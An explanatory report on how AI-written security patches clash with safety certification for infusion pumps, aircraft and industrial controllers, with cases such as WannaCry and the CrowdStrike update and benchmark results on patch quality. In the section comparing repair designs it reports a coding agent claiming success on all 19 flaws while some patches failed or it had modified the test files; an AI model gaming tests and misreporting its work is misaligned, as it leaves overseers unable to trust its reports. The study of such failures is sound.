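# Rapid automated security fixes and safety certification in medical devices, aircraft and industrial control

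## What is certified change control, and why does rapid automated repair conflict with it?

Certified change control is the procedure manufacturers and operators follow to change software that they have already shown to be safe. It applies to medical devices, aircraft and operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power, water and manufacturing. In each field, a regulator, an independent assessor or the manufacturer's own quality organisation accepts one exact version of the software and its configuration, called the certified baseline, for use. Anyone who wants to change the baseline must propose, analyse and test the change, obtain approval and keep a record, which can take weeks or years.

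In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for fully automated systems, a patch took about 45 minutes on average and a successful task cost about $152, according to DARPA, the US defence research agency that ran it. ARPA-H, DARPA's health counterpart and a co-funder of the contest, reported in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* that the entrants found 54 vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an attacker could use) planted in open-source software and patched 43 of them. By November 2026, AI had also found widespread flaws in embedded software in critical infrastructure, faster and more cheaply than people could, according to Geller (2026) in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*. An autonomous defender is an AI agent that detects vulnerabilities or attacks and acts on them with little or no human approval for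 each step. In a certified system, such an agent can have a fix ready long before anyone is allowed to install it.

### Why a one-line fix reopens the approval

A safety approval rests on evidence about one particular version of a system. *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) lists safety analyses, specifications, test results, reviews and source code among this evidence. Manufacturers often arrange it into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. If an engineer changes one line of version 4.2 to make version 4.3, the existing test reports still describe 4.2, and nobody has yet shown that they hold for 4.3.

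Two almost identical versions of a program can behave differently, because a program follows different paths for different inputs and an edit in one place can alter behaviour elsewhere. Under FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, a manufacturer must re-establish the validation status of the software after any change, however small. The agency examined 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and traced 242 of them to software. It attributed 192 of those, or 79%, to defects introduced by changes made after the product's first release. The figures are old, and they give no failure rate per change because they do not count the changes that caused no trouble. They do show that modification was the main source of recalled software faults in that period.

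### An infusion pump with a memory flaw

A hypothetical infusion pump, a bedside machine that delivers a drug at a set rate, uses one processor to drive the motor and another to handle the hospital network. The pump receives its drug library, the file of dose limits for each medicine, over that network. The parser, the code that reads incoming messages, copies each message into a fixed-size block of memory without checking its length. A message that is too long overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker can write the excess so that the network processor runs instructions the attacker chose.

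An AI agent finds the flaw and adds a length check so that the parser drops any message that is too long. Less than an hour after the agent starts, the attack no longer works and every available test passes.

Real pumps have had this kind of flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA described eight vulnerabilities in one model in *Smiths Medical Medfusion 4000 Wireless Syringe Infusion Pump Vulnerabilities (Update A)* (2017). In one, a third-party component copied input without checking its size, which allowed an attacker to run code remotely. The manufacturer had separated the communications module from the therapeutic module, but CISA warned that an attacker might be able to compromise both.

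### The steps of a controlled change

Certified change control follows much the same sequence for a medical pump, an aircraft and a chemical plant, although the names and paperwork differ. It begins with a problem report, which records the fault, the affected versions and whether the fault affects safety.

The next step is change impact analysis, in which engineers work out which requirements, functions and earlier test results a change could affect, and so how much of the earlier work they must repeat. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk, 2016) describes a maker of industrial control systems whose developers answer twelve questions before they commit a change to the code. The questions cover the affected versions, the modified files, the documents that need revision and the tests to run again. The answers become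 part of the safety case that the company presents to an external assessor. For the pump, someone would have to ask which other message types pass through the same parser, and what the motor processor does if the parser drops a message the processor is waiting for.

Implementation is the edit itself, although FDA wants the specification updated first. The order matters because the pump's specification must state the longest message the pump accepts and what it does with a longer one, such as sounding an alarm, requesting the message again, or carrying on with the old drug library. How the pump responds is a clinical decision, and the agent has already made it by writing a patch that silently drops the message.

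Engineers then verify the change by checking that the software meets its written requirements. Validation means checking that those requirements, and the software that fulfils them, serve the user's needs in the intended use. The pump's length check could pass verification but fail validation. If a large hospital's drug library is longer than the limit, the patched pump rejects a legitimate update and keeps enforcing outdated dose limits. This kind of fault is called a regression, because the change broke something that worked before. Regression testing means rerunning tests that the program used to pass and comparing the results to find such faults.

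Someone other than the author of a change should approve it. FDA calls self-validation "extremely difficult" and prefers an independent evaluation, especially when the risk is high. After approval, the manufacturer releases the update. Where the product allows it, the manufacturer can update a few systems first and the rest only if those keep working properly. Finally, the manufacturer records the new baseline and keeps the tests and results. Incomplete records make the next change harder because engineers cannot rerun tests that nobody kept.

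### Where the time goes

Measurements are scarce. Borg and colleagues knew of no earlier in-depth study of change impact analysis, and their own evidence comes from 14 interviews at one company. One senior engineer there estimated that fixing a normal fault takes about a person-week from start to finish, and that impact analysis takes roughly a tenth of that, or about four hours. Other interviewees gave averages from five minutes to two days, and one junior developer remembered a case that took several months of calendar time.

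The engineers struggled to work out which requirements a change touched, which documents needed revision and which tests it affected indirectly. Neither junior nor senior staff named the source code among their main difficulties. One engineer doubted the answers in his own analyses: "I cannot evaluate it. I am the judge." The wider survey by de la Vara and colleagues, with 97 respondents in 16 fields, supports this finding. Respondents most often did this work entirely by hand, and their most common complaint was poor tool support. A coding agent that speeds up only the edit therefore doesn't address the main difficulties.

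Physical testing also delays fixes, and faster coding does not shorten it. FDA describes trials at a user's site, on the actual hardware, that continue long enough for the system to meet a wide range of conditions. The equipment needed to test a fix for an old product may also no longer exist. Car makers test software on rigs that cost from $50,000 each and prefer to rebuild them for newer models (Leverett, Clayton and Anderson, 2017, *Standardisation and Certification of the ‘Internet of Things’*). A full test campaign may cost nearly as much for one fix as for twenty, so manufacturers have a reason to save fixes up and release them together.

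The amount of this work a change needs depends on the software's assurance level, a grade of required rigour set by how bad a failure would be. Aviation has design assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. Industrial systems have safety integrity levels from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. The pump's network code might have a lower grade than the code that drives its motor, and a fix confined to the network code would then need less evidence. But that reduction depends on the isolation between the two processors, which the flaw may let an attacker bypass.

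### Accidents and adversaries

The safety consultancy Adelard distinguishes safety, which concerns the damage a system can do to its environment, from security, which concerns the damage the environment can do to the system. It connects the two in its slogan, "If it's not secure, it's not safe". One of its examples is a 2014 attack on a German steel mill, in which intruders overrode safety controls and caused extensive damage to a blast furnace.

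The two kinds of argument become outdated in different ways. A safety argument deals with accidents caused by worn parts, operator errors or unlucky combinations of inputs. Engineers can estimate how often these occur, and the estimate holds as long as the system and its circumstances stay the same. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) makes clear that a change in design, operation or surroundings can invalidate it. For example, moving a hospital's pumps from an isolated network to a shared one changes their safety argument even if the software stays the same.

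A security argument also depends on what attackers know, which can change overnight even if the product and its surroundings do not. In October 2026 an autonomous research system found four vulnerabilities in EPICS, control software for scientific facilities such as particle accelerators. The flaws were between 14.5 and 31.5 years old, and the search took three hours and 49 minutes, according to a security vendor's comment published in *AI uncovers decades-old vulnerabilities in EPICS software* (The IT Nerd, 2026). The same vendor said that facilities freeze their installations for years at a time because rebuilding a control system means stopping experiments.

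When analysts assess accidents, they can discount an over-long message if the pump almost never receives one by chance, but they also can't rely on that rarity once an attacker might send one on purpose.

Change control is based on the assumption that a system is safe to leave unchanged while people review a proposed change. That is usually right when the concern is accidents. But once an attacker knows about a flaw, leaving the system unchanged is dangerous, and the danger can grow while the fix awaits approval.

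### The automated repair loop

An automated repair system works in a loop, detecting flaws, locating them in the code, and generating, testing and deploying patches. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the middle steps in detail. The system starts from proof of the flaw, typically a crashing input produced by a fuzzer, a tool that runs software on many generated inputs. Analysis tools trace the crash back to suspicious functions. A large language model receives those functions and the crash report, with instructions to change as little as possible, and writes a patch. The system compiles the patched program in an isolated environment, replays the crashing input and runs the project's functional tests. If anything fails, the error logs go back to the model for another attempt.

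Xu and colleagues' benchmark counts a patch as correct if the crash is gone and the tests pass. A more careful term is "plausible patch", meaning one that passes the available tests but may still be wrong. Xu and colleagues mention patches that break a program by rejecting valid inputs, and the pump's length check carries the same risk. The loop covers some steps of change control in part and others not at all.

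| Repair loop | Step of change control it meets | Work that remains for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Problem report | Find every released version with the flaw; judge the danger to patients |
| Locate | Part of change impact analysis | Trace the effects on requirements, documents and earlier tests |
| Generate | Implementation | Specify what the pump does with a message it rejects |
| Test | Part of verification and regression testing | Run the affected tests on real pumps; validate the change in clinical use |
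| Deploy | Release | Obtain independent approval first; record the new baseline afterwards |

An agent could also do some of the work in the right-hand column. Whether its output would count as evidence depends on tool qualification, which means showing that a development or checking tool is trustworthy enough that people don't have to fully check its output by other means. De la Vara and colleagues note that in many fields people must formally review what an unqualified tool produces. In those fields, an unqualified agent would speed up the writing but not the review.

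### Two hazards

Some people see delay as the greater danger. Leverett and colleagues argue that connected products need regular updates to keep the period of exposure short, although they expect the move from inspection before sale to monthly upgrades to be "a severe shock to the regulatory system". In healthcare, the average time to patch software is 491 days, according to an ARPA-H official in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. On this view, following a procedure that leaves a known vulnerability open for more than a year means accepting a hazard without anyone having to sign for it.

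Others worry more about unverified changes. According to de la Vara and colleagues, inadequate impact analysis has contributed to accidents or near-accidents in practically every field, including the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket. A bad patch also reaches more devices than most attacks, because an intruder has to reach each pump, whereas an official update can put the same fault into the whole fleet. The safety specialist Peter Ladkin doubts that code from a language model can meet the existing standards. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Ladkin (2025) counts more than 50 documentation requirements in the software part of IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety electronics, and expects no human assessor to accept a model's output as assurance that they have been met. Agents have improved since he wrote that in July 2025, but better code does not resolve his objection, which is about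 who vouches for the evidence.

An attack during the wait for a patch and harm from the patch itself are both real hazards. People disagree mostly about how likely each one is and how well other protections work in the meantime. A patch is only one form of remediation, which is any action that reduces the risk from a vulnerability to an acceptable level. A hospital can also use a compensating control, a safeguard outside the device such as a firewall rule. One type is the virtual patch, a network filter that blocks the traffic needed to exploit the flaw without changing the device's software.

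These measures can have side effects. CISA suggested that hospitals consider disconnecting the Medfusion pump from the network until they could install the manufacturer's fix. The pump would still deliver drugs, but clinical staff would have to enter changes to the drug library by hand.

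## What does waiting for a verified fix cost, and what does a bad fix cost?

There are good figures on attacks during the wait for a patch and on faulty patches for ordinary office computers, but far fewer for medical pumps, aircraft and plant controllers.

### How long US agencies may wait

In June 2026 the US government put numbers on acceptable delay. CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which orders federal agencies to fix their most dangerous vulnerabilities quickly and lets them postpone the rest. Four questions decide how urgent a flaw is, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington:

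- Is the vulnerable machine exposed to the public internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, its list of flaws that attackers have already used?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attack give partial or total control of the machine?

Depending on the answers, an agency has three, 14 or 60 days to fix the flaw, or it may wait until the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that a flaw that meets all four criteria gets three days. The agency must then check whether an attacker got in before the patch was installed, because patching does not remove an intruder. CISA's guidance has agencies save the machine's memory before they patch it, since switching the machine off would erase that evidence. They have 24 hours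 for both jobs and 72 hours to finish a report on what they found.

CISA set the short deadlines partly because it expects AI to shrink the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks on machines that lack it. Attackers can compare the new version of a program with the old one to see what the manufacturer corrected. This is a problem for certified equipment, because a pump maker that publishes a fix before hospitals can install it shows attackers where to look for the flaw.

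Two CISA officials, Chris Butera and Jonathan Spring, wrote that defenders were already struggling to keep up. They cited Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix was 43 days.

The directive can demand quick fixes for a few flaws because it allows more time for most. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to come up often. He said on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them, CyberScoop reported.

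Private hospitals and device manufacturers do not have to follow the directive, although CISA encourages them to. But FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires providers to follow matching rules by December 7, 2026.

The three-day deadline probably would not apply to the infusion pump with the faulty parser, even in a federal hospital. An attacker could automate the attack and take over the network processor, but the pump is on an internal network and so does not meet the exposure criterion. An agency may later get more time if it takes a system off the internet, or less if CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue.

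### Where the figure of 491 days comes from

Hospitals are nowhere near these deadlines if the usual average of 491 days, or about 16 months, is right.

Jen Roberts, the ARPA-H official who gave the figure at the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, applied it to patching software in general, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Jim O'Neill, deputy secretary of the US Department of Health and Human Services, used it in a presentation on the same contest and contrasted it with 60 to 90 days in most other industries, CyberScoop reported. The same month, *Operation Patchlight* (2025), an essay from the Washington think tank IFP, applied it more narrowly to critical security updates for hospital equipment. A June 2026 Siemens Healthineers press release, posted by Hodson (2026), repeated the narrower version and credited the IFP essay in a footnote.

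These four uses probably have one origin. The essay's reading list recommends a 2024 ARPA-H presentation for its healthcare statistics. ARPA-H gave it to recruit contractors for UPGRADE, a programme to automate patching in hospitals, and Siemens Healthineers now holds a contract under it. So the number seems to come from an agency making the case for faster patching. None of the people who repeat the number explain which devices the average covers, when the measurement starts, or how they count devices that nobody ever patches. On its programme page, ARPA-H says only that patching healthcare technology at scale takes "over a year".

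Such definitions can change the answer severalfold. Cobalt's *Healthcare industry takes 8 months to resolve half of serious vulnerabilities* draws on penetration tests, in which an organisation hires people to attack its systems. Among the serious flaws that healthcare organisations fixed, the median time to fix was 58 days. But they fixed only 57% of all serious flaws, and it took eight months to fix half of the total.

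Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on devices in *Patching Up*. They interviewed 23 people at nine healthcare organisations and three manufacturers, and collected data on how 25 devices received updates. Patching was laborious and costly for both the healthcare organisations and the manufacturers, and they question whether healthcare can take on conventional security patching without being overwhelmed. They give no average to replace the 491 days, which is best treated as a rough estimate of "more than a year".

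Patching can be slow because staff may have to go to each device and update it by hand, said a specialist interviewed in Healthcare Brew's *A pro explains how to upgrade patch management in healthcare* (2024). Some of the delay is also useful caution. Even when the vendor has approved a patch, the specialist added, nobody may have evidence that it works alongside other vendors' devices in a given hospital. *Operational disruption in healthcare associated with software functionality issue* is a case report on a security patch that interrupted hospital work.

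Meanwhile the backlog is growing. Healthcare organisations fixed 6% of the security risks they identified in the first half of 2026, down from 23% a year earlier, according to Paubox's *Healthcare cybersecurity risk remediation drops to 6%*. They also found 60% more critical or high-severity flaws. If the total number of risks had also grown by 60% and they had fixed as many as before, the share would have fallen only to about 14%, so they seem to be fixing fewer risks as well as finding more.

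### Faster attacks on old weaknesses

Attackers now use AI agents too, and so far the agents have mainly made them faster. On November 30, 2026, CISA published an alert about such tools after responding to numerous incidents in federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. In Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, the consultant Patrick Miller summarises the alert's main finding, which is that the tools let attackers target more organisations and try more routes in less time, but the tactics and the flaws are not new. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reached a similar view six days before the alert. It saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but judged that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities.

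Microsoft described a group that used one of these tools and in several cases gained privileged access to a victim's cloud systems within three hours of first contact. Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms, and most saw breaches rise by between 30% and 100% in October 2026, though some compared the month with October 2025 and others with the rest of 2026.

The attacks use old techniques, but these still work on a hospital device that is missing a year-old patch. Even before these tools appeared, John Riggi of the American Hospital Association warned that attackers exploit a known vulnerability within two weeks of its release, often before hospitals can test and install a patch.

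*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's model Claude helped develop attack strategies against programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run equipment at water utilities and in other industries. The tests give no success rate for attacks on working plants. Miller points out that owners of operational technology (OT) have never been able to patch as fast as attackers move, and argues that they should concentrate on making their controllers harder to reach.

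The record for medical devices shows much less harm. FDA's *Cybersecurity* page lists safety alerts issued between 2013 and 2025 for pumps, pacemakers, patient monitors and other equipment. The agency knows of no case among them in which a cyberattack injured or killed a patient, or in which someone deliberately attacked a device in clinical use. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, since clinicians usually attribute a malfunctioning pump to an ordinary fault. Still, the lack of known harm counts against rushing a fix into a medical device.

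### WannaCry

An attacker can disable medical equipment without targeting it. On May 12, 2017, WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, began spreading by itself between Windows computers. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited on March 14, 59 days earlier. A hospital that allowed itself 60 days to install the patch could still have been unprotected when the attack began.

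The UK's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It infected 34 of them. The other 46 were disrupted without being infected, often because staff shut down systems or disconnected equipment as a precaution. The NHS identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the true total at more than 19,000. Five areas had to send emergency patients elsewhere. No one reported harm to a patient.

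The attack also left unpatched NHS medical equipment unable to function, according to *Cyber Autonomy* (2020). Some scanners and other devices ran Windows, which hospitals often could not update themselves because the vendor controlled the software. In those hospitals, change control delayed the patch, and the equipment stayed out of use until it was repaired.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

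Seven years later, a faulty update to Falcon, a security program sold by CrowdStrike, caused similar disruption with no attacker involved. Falcon watches computers for signs of attack. On Windows, part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole machine.

CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. It tested new versions of the program at length, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It also sent out small files of detection rules to help Falcon recognise new kinds of attack. It treated these files as data and checked them less thoroughly. Customers could not delay them, and the company did not use a staged rollout for them, which would have started with a few systems.

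CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published in August 2024, traces the fault to February of that year. A new version of Falcon introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but its code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody noticed, because the test rule and the first real rules accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never looked for the missing value. The new rule type passed a stress test in March, and several rules of that type then worked without trouble on customers' machines.

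On July 19 CrowdStrike prepared two more rules, one of which needed a particular value in field 21. An automated checker passed the file because it was also built on the assumption that Falcon would have 21 values to work with. CrowdStrike relied on the checker, the March test and the earlier successes, and did not first run the new rules in the part of Falcon that would interpret them. At 04:09 UTC it released the file to customers everywhere. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first value, it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. Like the infusion pump's parser, Falcon did not check the length of its input.

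CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices. Many crashed again on every restart before they could download the corrected file, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at around $500 million. Some hospitals postponed surgery and appointments. Tully and colleagues at the University of California San Diego later looked at hospital services visible from the internet and detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. CrowdStrike disputed the result because the researchers had not confirmed that the affected networks ran its software. If the count is roughly right, the update disrupted about a third of the hospitals studied, similar to the share of English trusts that WannaCry disrupted.

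CrowdStrike's rule file skipped the slower checks because defenders need to respond to new attacks quickly, which is also why people now want automated repair. The change was tiny and had passed every available test. One accident cannot show how often such updates fail, and CrowdStrike had sent out many rule files safely. But sending this one to a small group first would probably have kept it from reaching everyone else, because the crashes began almost at once. The company has since introduced staged releases for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them.

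### The Abbott pacemaker update of 2017

Regulators seldom publish the odds that a security fix will disable a device. The FDA did so in August 2017, when Abbott released new firmware, the software built into a device, for pacemakers from St. Jude Medical, which it had acquired. An outside research firm had found vulnerabilities in the pacemakers the year before. The update covered 465,000 devices implanted in the US, according to the American Hospital Association. It took about three minutes and required a clinic visit.

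FDA's notice gave failure rates from the manufacturer's earlier firmware updates. If those rates held for all 465,000 pacemakers, about 14 devices (0.003%) would stop working completely, about 107 (0.023%) would lose their programmed settings, and about 750 (0.161%) would fail to complete the update and go back to the old firmware.

Neither FDA nor Abbott recommended removing the pacemakers as a precaution or told patients to hurry. Doctors were to discuss the update at each patient's next regular visit and decide with the patient whether it was appropriate, considering the device's age and how much the patient depended on it. Fornell (2017) reported that, for patients who could not do without pacing, FDA suggested doing the update at a facility with temporary pacing and a replacement device available. Staff were to save the pacemaker's settings before the update.

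If an attack and a failed update do equal harm, updating every pacemaker is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 14 successful attacks over the devices' remaining life. FDA knew of no successful attacks, so a regulator might be in no hurry. But an attack could have gone undetected, and one that worked on a single pacemaker might have worked on thousands.

*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a later study in which 25% of patients had the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. That is reassuring about common faults but provides little evidence about the rare complete failure. At a rate of 0.003%, researchers would have to follow about 33,000 updated patients to expect one.

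### A break-even sum for 10,000 pumps

The same comparison can include time. Suppose a health system owns 10,000 of the infusion pumps and has an untested patch that stops the attack completely. All the numbers that follow are invented. If the patch is installed today, the chance that it disables a pump is 1 in 500. After 30 days of verification, engineers have found and corrected most of its faults, and the chance falls to 1 in 20,000. Assume that a disabled pump and a successfully attacked pump do equal harm.

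If the hospitals install the patch today, they should expect to lose 20 pumps. If they wait, they should expect to lose half a pump to the patch, plus however many attackers reach in the meantime. Waiting therefore saves 19.5 pumps, and it costs 30 days of exposure for each of the 10,000. The two options are equal when the rate of successful attacks, per pump per day, is

(0.002 − 0.00005) / 30 = 0.000065

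The break-even rate is about two successful attacks every three days across the fleet. If attacks are more common than that, patching now is better than waiting. Only some of the assumptions affect this rate much.

| Change to the example | Break-even rate per pump per day | Successful attacks in the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000065 | One every 1.5 days |
| Verification takes 3 days | 0.00065 | 6.5 a day |
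| Verification takes 491 days | 0.000004 | One every 25 days |
| The untested patch disables only 1 pump in 5,000 | 0.000005 | One every 20 days |
| An attack does ten times as much harm as a failure | 0.0000065 | One every 15 days |
| Verification removes every fault | 0.000067 | One every 1.5 days |

Making verification perfect adds almost nothing, because 30 days of verification already removes nearly all the risk. If verification took three days instead of 30, waiting would be worthwhile even with ten times as many attacks. A better first patch from the agent weakens the case for waiting, because it leaves fewer faults for verification to catch.

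The sum also treats the 30 days as a single block, but testing rarely works that way. Suppose the first five days find most of the faults and bring the risk down to 1 in 5,000, and the other 25 days bring it down to 1 in 20,000. Suppose also that attackers succeed at a rate of 0.00003 per pump per day, which is below the break-even rate. The hospital would then expect to lose 20 pumps by installing the patch today and 9.5 by waiting the full month, so waiting is better in the original sum. Installing it on day five would reduce the expected loss to 3.5. Another day of testing is worthwhile only if it removes more risk than a day of exposure adds.

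### What the sum leaves out

If a patch has a 1 in 500 chance of disabling any given pump, about 20 pumps out of 10,000 might fail, scattered over many wards where nurses can replace them with spares, or there might be a 1 in 500 chance that all 10,000 fail together. The average loss is 20 pumps either way, but in the second case there would be no spares, and patients could die for lack of a working pump. The CrowdStrike failure was closer to the second case.

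A staged rollout helps far more with fleet-wide faults than with scattered ones. If the hospitals patch 100 pumps first and a fleet-wide fault shows immediately, they lose at most 100 pumps instead of 10,000, and the average loss drops from 20 pumps to 0.2. If the failures are scattered, the chance that any of the first 100 pumps will fail is only about 18%, so the hospitals would probably go on to patch the rest. Attacks can also hit a whole fleet together, as WannaCry did, so the harm from waiting can likewise be fleet-wide or scattered.

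The assumption of equal harm is doubtful as well. A pump that stops will normally sound an alarm, and a nurse can fetch another. An attacker who gets from the network processor to the motor could change the dose without setting off an alarm, which would be much worse. An attacker who only crashes the network connection would do less harm than a bad patch. The balance also depends on the patient. A few minutes without a drug may be harmless for one person and fatal for another who needs it to maintain blood pressure.

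The attack rate is the hardest number to obtain. A quiet period shows only the rate before attackers learned of the flaw or had a tool to exploit it. If 10,000 pumps went five days without a successful attack, a statistician could be 95% confident that the rate over those days was below the break-even figure, as long as staff would have noticed any attack and attacks strike pumps independently. But WannaCry infected no NHS trusts for the first 58 days after Microsoft released its patch, then disrupted at least 80 within a week.

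## How reliable are patches written by AI?

The break-even calculation for the pumps used invented figures for the quality of an agent's first patch. Researchers have measured a related quantity, how often a patch that passed every automatic check is found to be wrong through expert review or harder tests. In most of the 2026 results, between about one in six and nearly half of these patches were wrong.

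### How a repair agent builds a patch

A repair agent usually gets the crashing input and a report from a sanitizer, a tool built into the test version of the program that halts it at the first illegal memory access. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, can point out flaws that never cause a crash, but its warning does not prove that an attacker can reach the faulty line. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the seven finalists of the AI Cyber Challenge and found that three also wrote patches for suspected flaws they could not trigger, but delayed submitting them because wrong patches lowered their scores.

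The agent then traces the crash back to suspicious functions, but this fails when the mistake is elsewhere, for example in a function that stored a bad value and finished long before the crash. Xu and colleagues warn that the functions named in the crash report are not enough to find it in such cases. Four of the finalists used a separate step to find the root cause, and three of those compared several crashing inputs to narrow it down.

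A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so a patching system has to choose which code to show it. Simple systems prioritize the suspect functions, the analysis results and the crash report, then shorten or drop the rest. More flexible agents look up code as they need it, for instance by requesting every call to a certain function.

The model then writes candidate patches. Team Atlanta, which won the contest, ran eight patching agents of different designs and stopped once one produced a patch that passed. Another team ran a single agent with 16 combinations of prompt and randomness setting.

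The finalists validated their patches in different ways. One skipped the project's own tests. Two briefly ran a fuzzer on the patched program to look for related crashes, and three had a language model review the patch.

Replaying the crashing input can make a patch look successful when the test itself has stopped working. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which the attack must work on the original program, fail on the patched one and work again once the patch is removed. All 23 patches in its trial passed, but only 11 were for an independent project. The paper presents the result as a prototype because judging a repair often takes project-specific tests and human review.

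If several candidate patches pass, the system has to choose among them. Four finalists calculated the smallest set of patches that would stop all the known crashes. One of them, Shellphish, waited at least an hour for more candidates and ranked them by how many crashes each one stopped. Choosing patches by the crashes they stop is a sensible way to avoid duplicates, but it does not show whether the patched program still works as intended.

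### Four designs compared

Xu and colleagues tested four designs of AI repair systems on 19 flaws from the contest, in six large Java projects. The first was a fixed workflow, which takes the same steps in the same order each time. The second was a single agent that chooses each step itself. The third was a multi-agent system, which divides diagnosis, planning, coding and checking among several agents that share a record of the work. The fourth was Claude Code, a general coding agent that Anthropic did not build specifically for security repair. Every system received the source code, a crashing input, the tests and the code change that had introduced the flaw.

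| Design | Patched with GPT-5 | Patched with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Median tokens per patch | Median time per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 8,000 | 15 minutes |
| Single agent | 12 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 10,000 | 8 minutes |
| Multi-agent | 13 of 19 | 8 of 19 | 92,000 | 12 minutes |
| Claude Code | not tested | 16 of 19 | 179,000 | 6 minutes |

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes, and their number largely determines the price. The medians come from the study's figures for individual flaws and cover only successful patches, made with GPT-5 in the first three designs and Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code.

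The general agent did best and was the fastest, but it used about 20 times as many tokens as the simpler designs. Splitting the work among several agents improved results slightly with one model and worsened them with the other. With only 19 flaws, the difference between 13 and 16 could be due to chance.

Claude Code reported success in all 19 cases. When the researchers ran the full tests, they found three cases in which the patched program failed or the agent had modified the test files. One of the failures was an endless loop in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The agent had stopped after its first edit, before checking the patch against all the crashing inputs. An agent's report of success is therefore weak evidence, and a manufacturer needs to run the tests somewhere the agent cannot change them.

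### A patch that passes and drops a command

Even the 16 successes were only plausible patches. The infusion pump shows how such a patch can still be wrong. This is the function that receives messages, with the agent's fix in place:

```c
#define BUF_SIZE 256
static uint8_t buf[BUF_SIZE];

int handle_message(const uint8_t *msg, size_t len)
{
    if (len >= BUF_SIZE)      /* added by the agent */
        return 0;             /* 0 means "command carried out" */
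    memcpy(buf, msg, len);
    return run_command(buf, len);
}
```

The added lines stop an attack in which a 300-byte message overflows the 256-byte block of memory, and the tests pass because all the test messages are short. But the new check also rejects a message of exactly 256 bytes, which would fit. If a command to lower a drug's maximum dose is exactly that long, the pump ignores it but returns the code for success, so the hospital's server records the new limit while the pump keeps enforcing the old one.

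A correct patch would use `>` instead of `>=` and return an error. The difference is one character and one number, and no test in the example would detect it.

Researchers call this overfitting, because the patch fits the test inputs and not the behaviour the tests were meant to represent. More automatic testing only partly helps. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch can pass the replay, the project's tests and a round of fuzzing while attackers can still reach the flaw by another route. The same paper says expert review is usually reliable but takes too much labour to keep up with the backlog of vulnerabilities.

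### What experts found in patches that had passed

Zhang and colleagues tested two repair tools, both using models from 2025, on the contest's 63 planted flaws. The tools received a working crash input for each flaw and had several attempts. Claude Code's patches for 53 flaws passed every automatic check, but reviewers judged 20 of those patches wrong (38%). MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent that searches the code and writes a patch, passed the checks on 57 flaws, and reviewers judged 26 of those patches wrong (46%). Model fees were about $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval. Checking the results by hand took a person-week for each tool.

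Some of the wrong patches hid the symptom and left the cause in place. For example, the agents often stopped an endless loop by adding a fixed limit on the number of repetitions. Other wrong patches blocked only the path that the crashing input had taken.

Some patches stopped the crash but changed what the program did. One made an image library produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Another rewrote links inside an archive when it should only have checked them. A few added new bugs, including a memory leak and a stray `break` statement that left part of an encoding routine unreachable.

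The contest systems did better. The two highest-scoring teams got 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzz the patched program or have a model criticise the patch. Shellphish submitted no wrong patches, though Zhang and colleagues suspect that strict filtering and the mix of flaws it patched explain much of that. Two other teams had more than two-thirds of their patches rejected, mostly because they submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges.

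*CodeMechanic* (2026) reports a hand audit of all 51 of its system's patches that had passed a test that replayed the attack. Seventeen (33%) broke something the program was supposed to do. Another 17 blocked the reported flaw but left related problems that the developers' own fix had resolved. The remaining 17 were equivalent to the developers' fix.

### Attacking the patch

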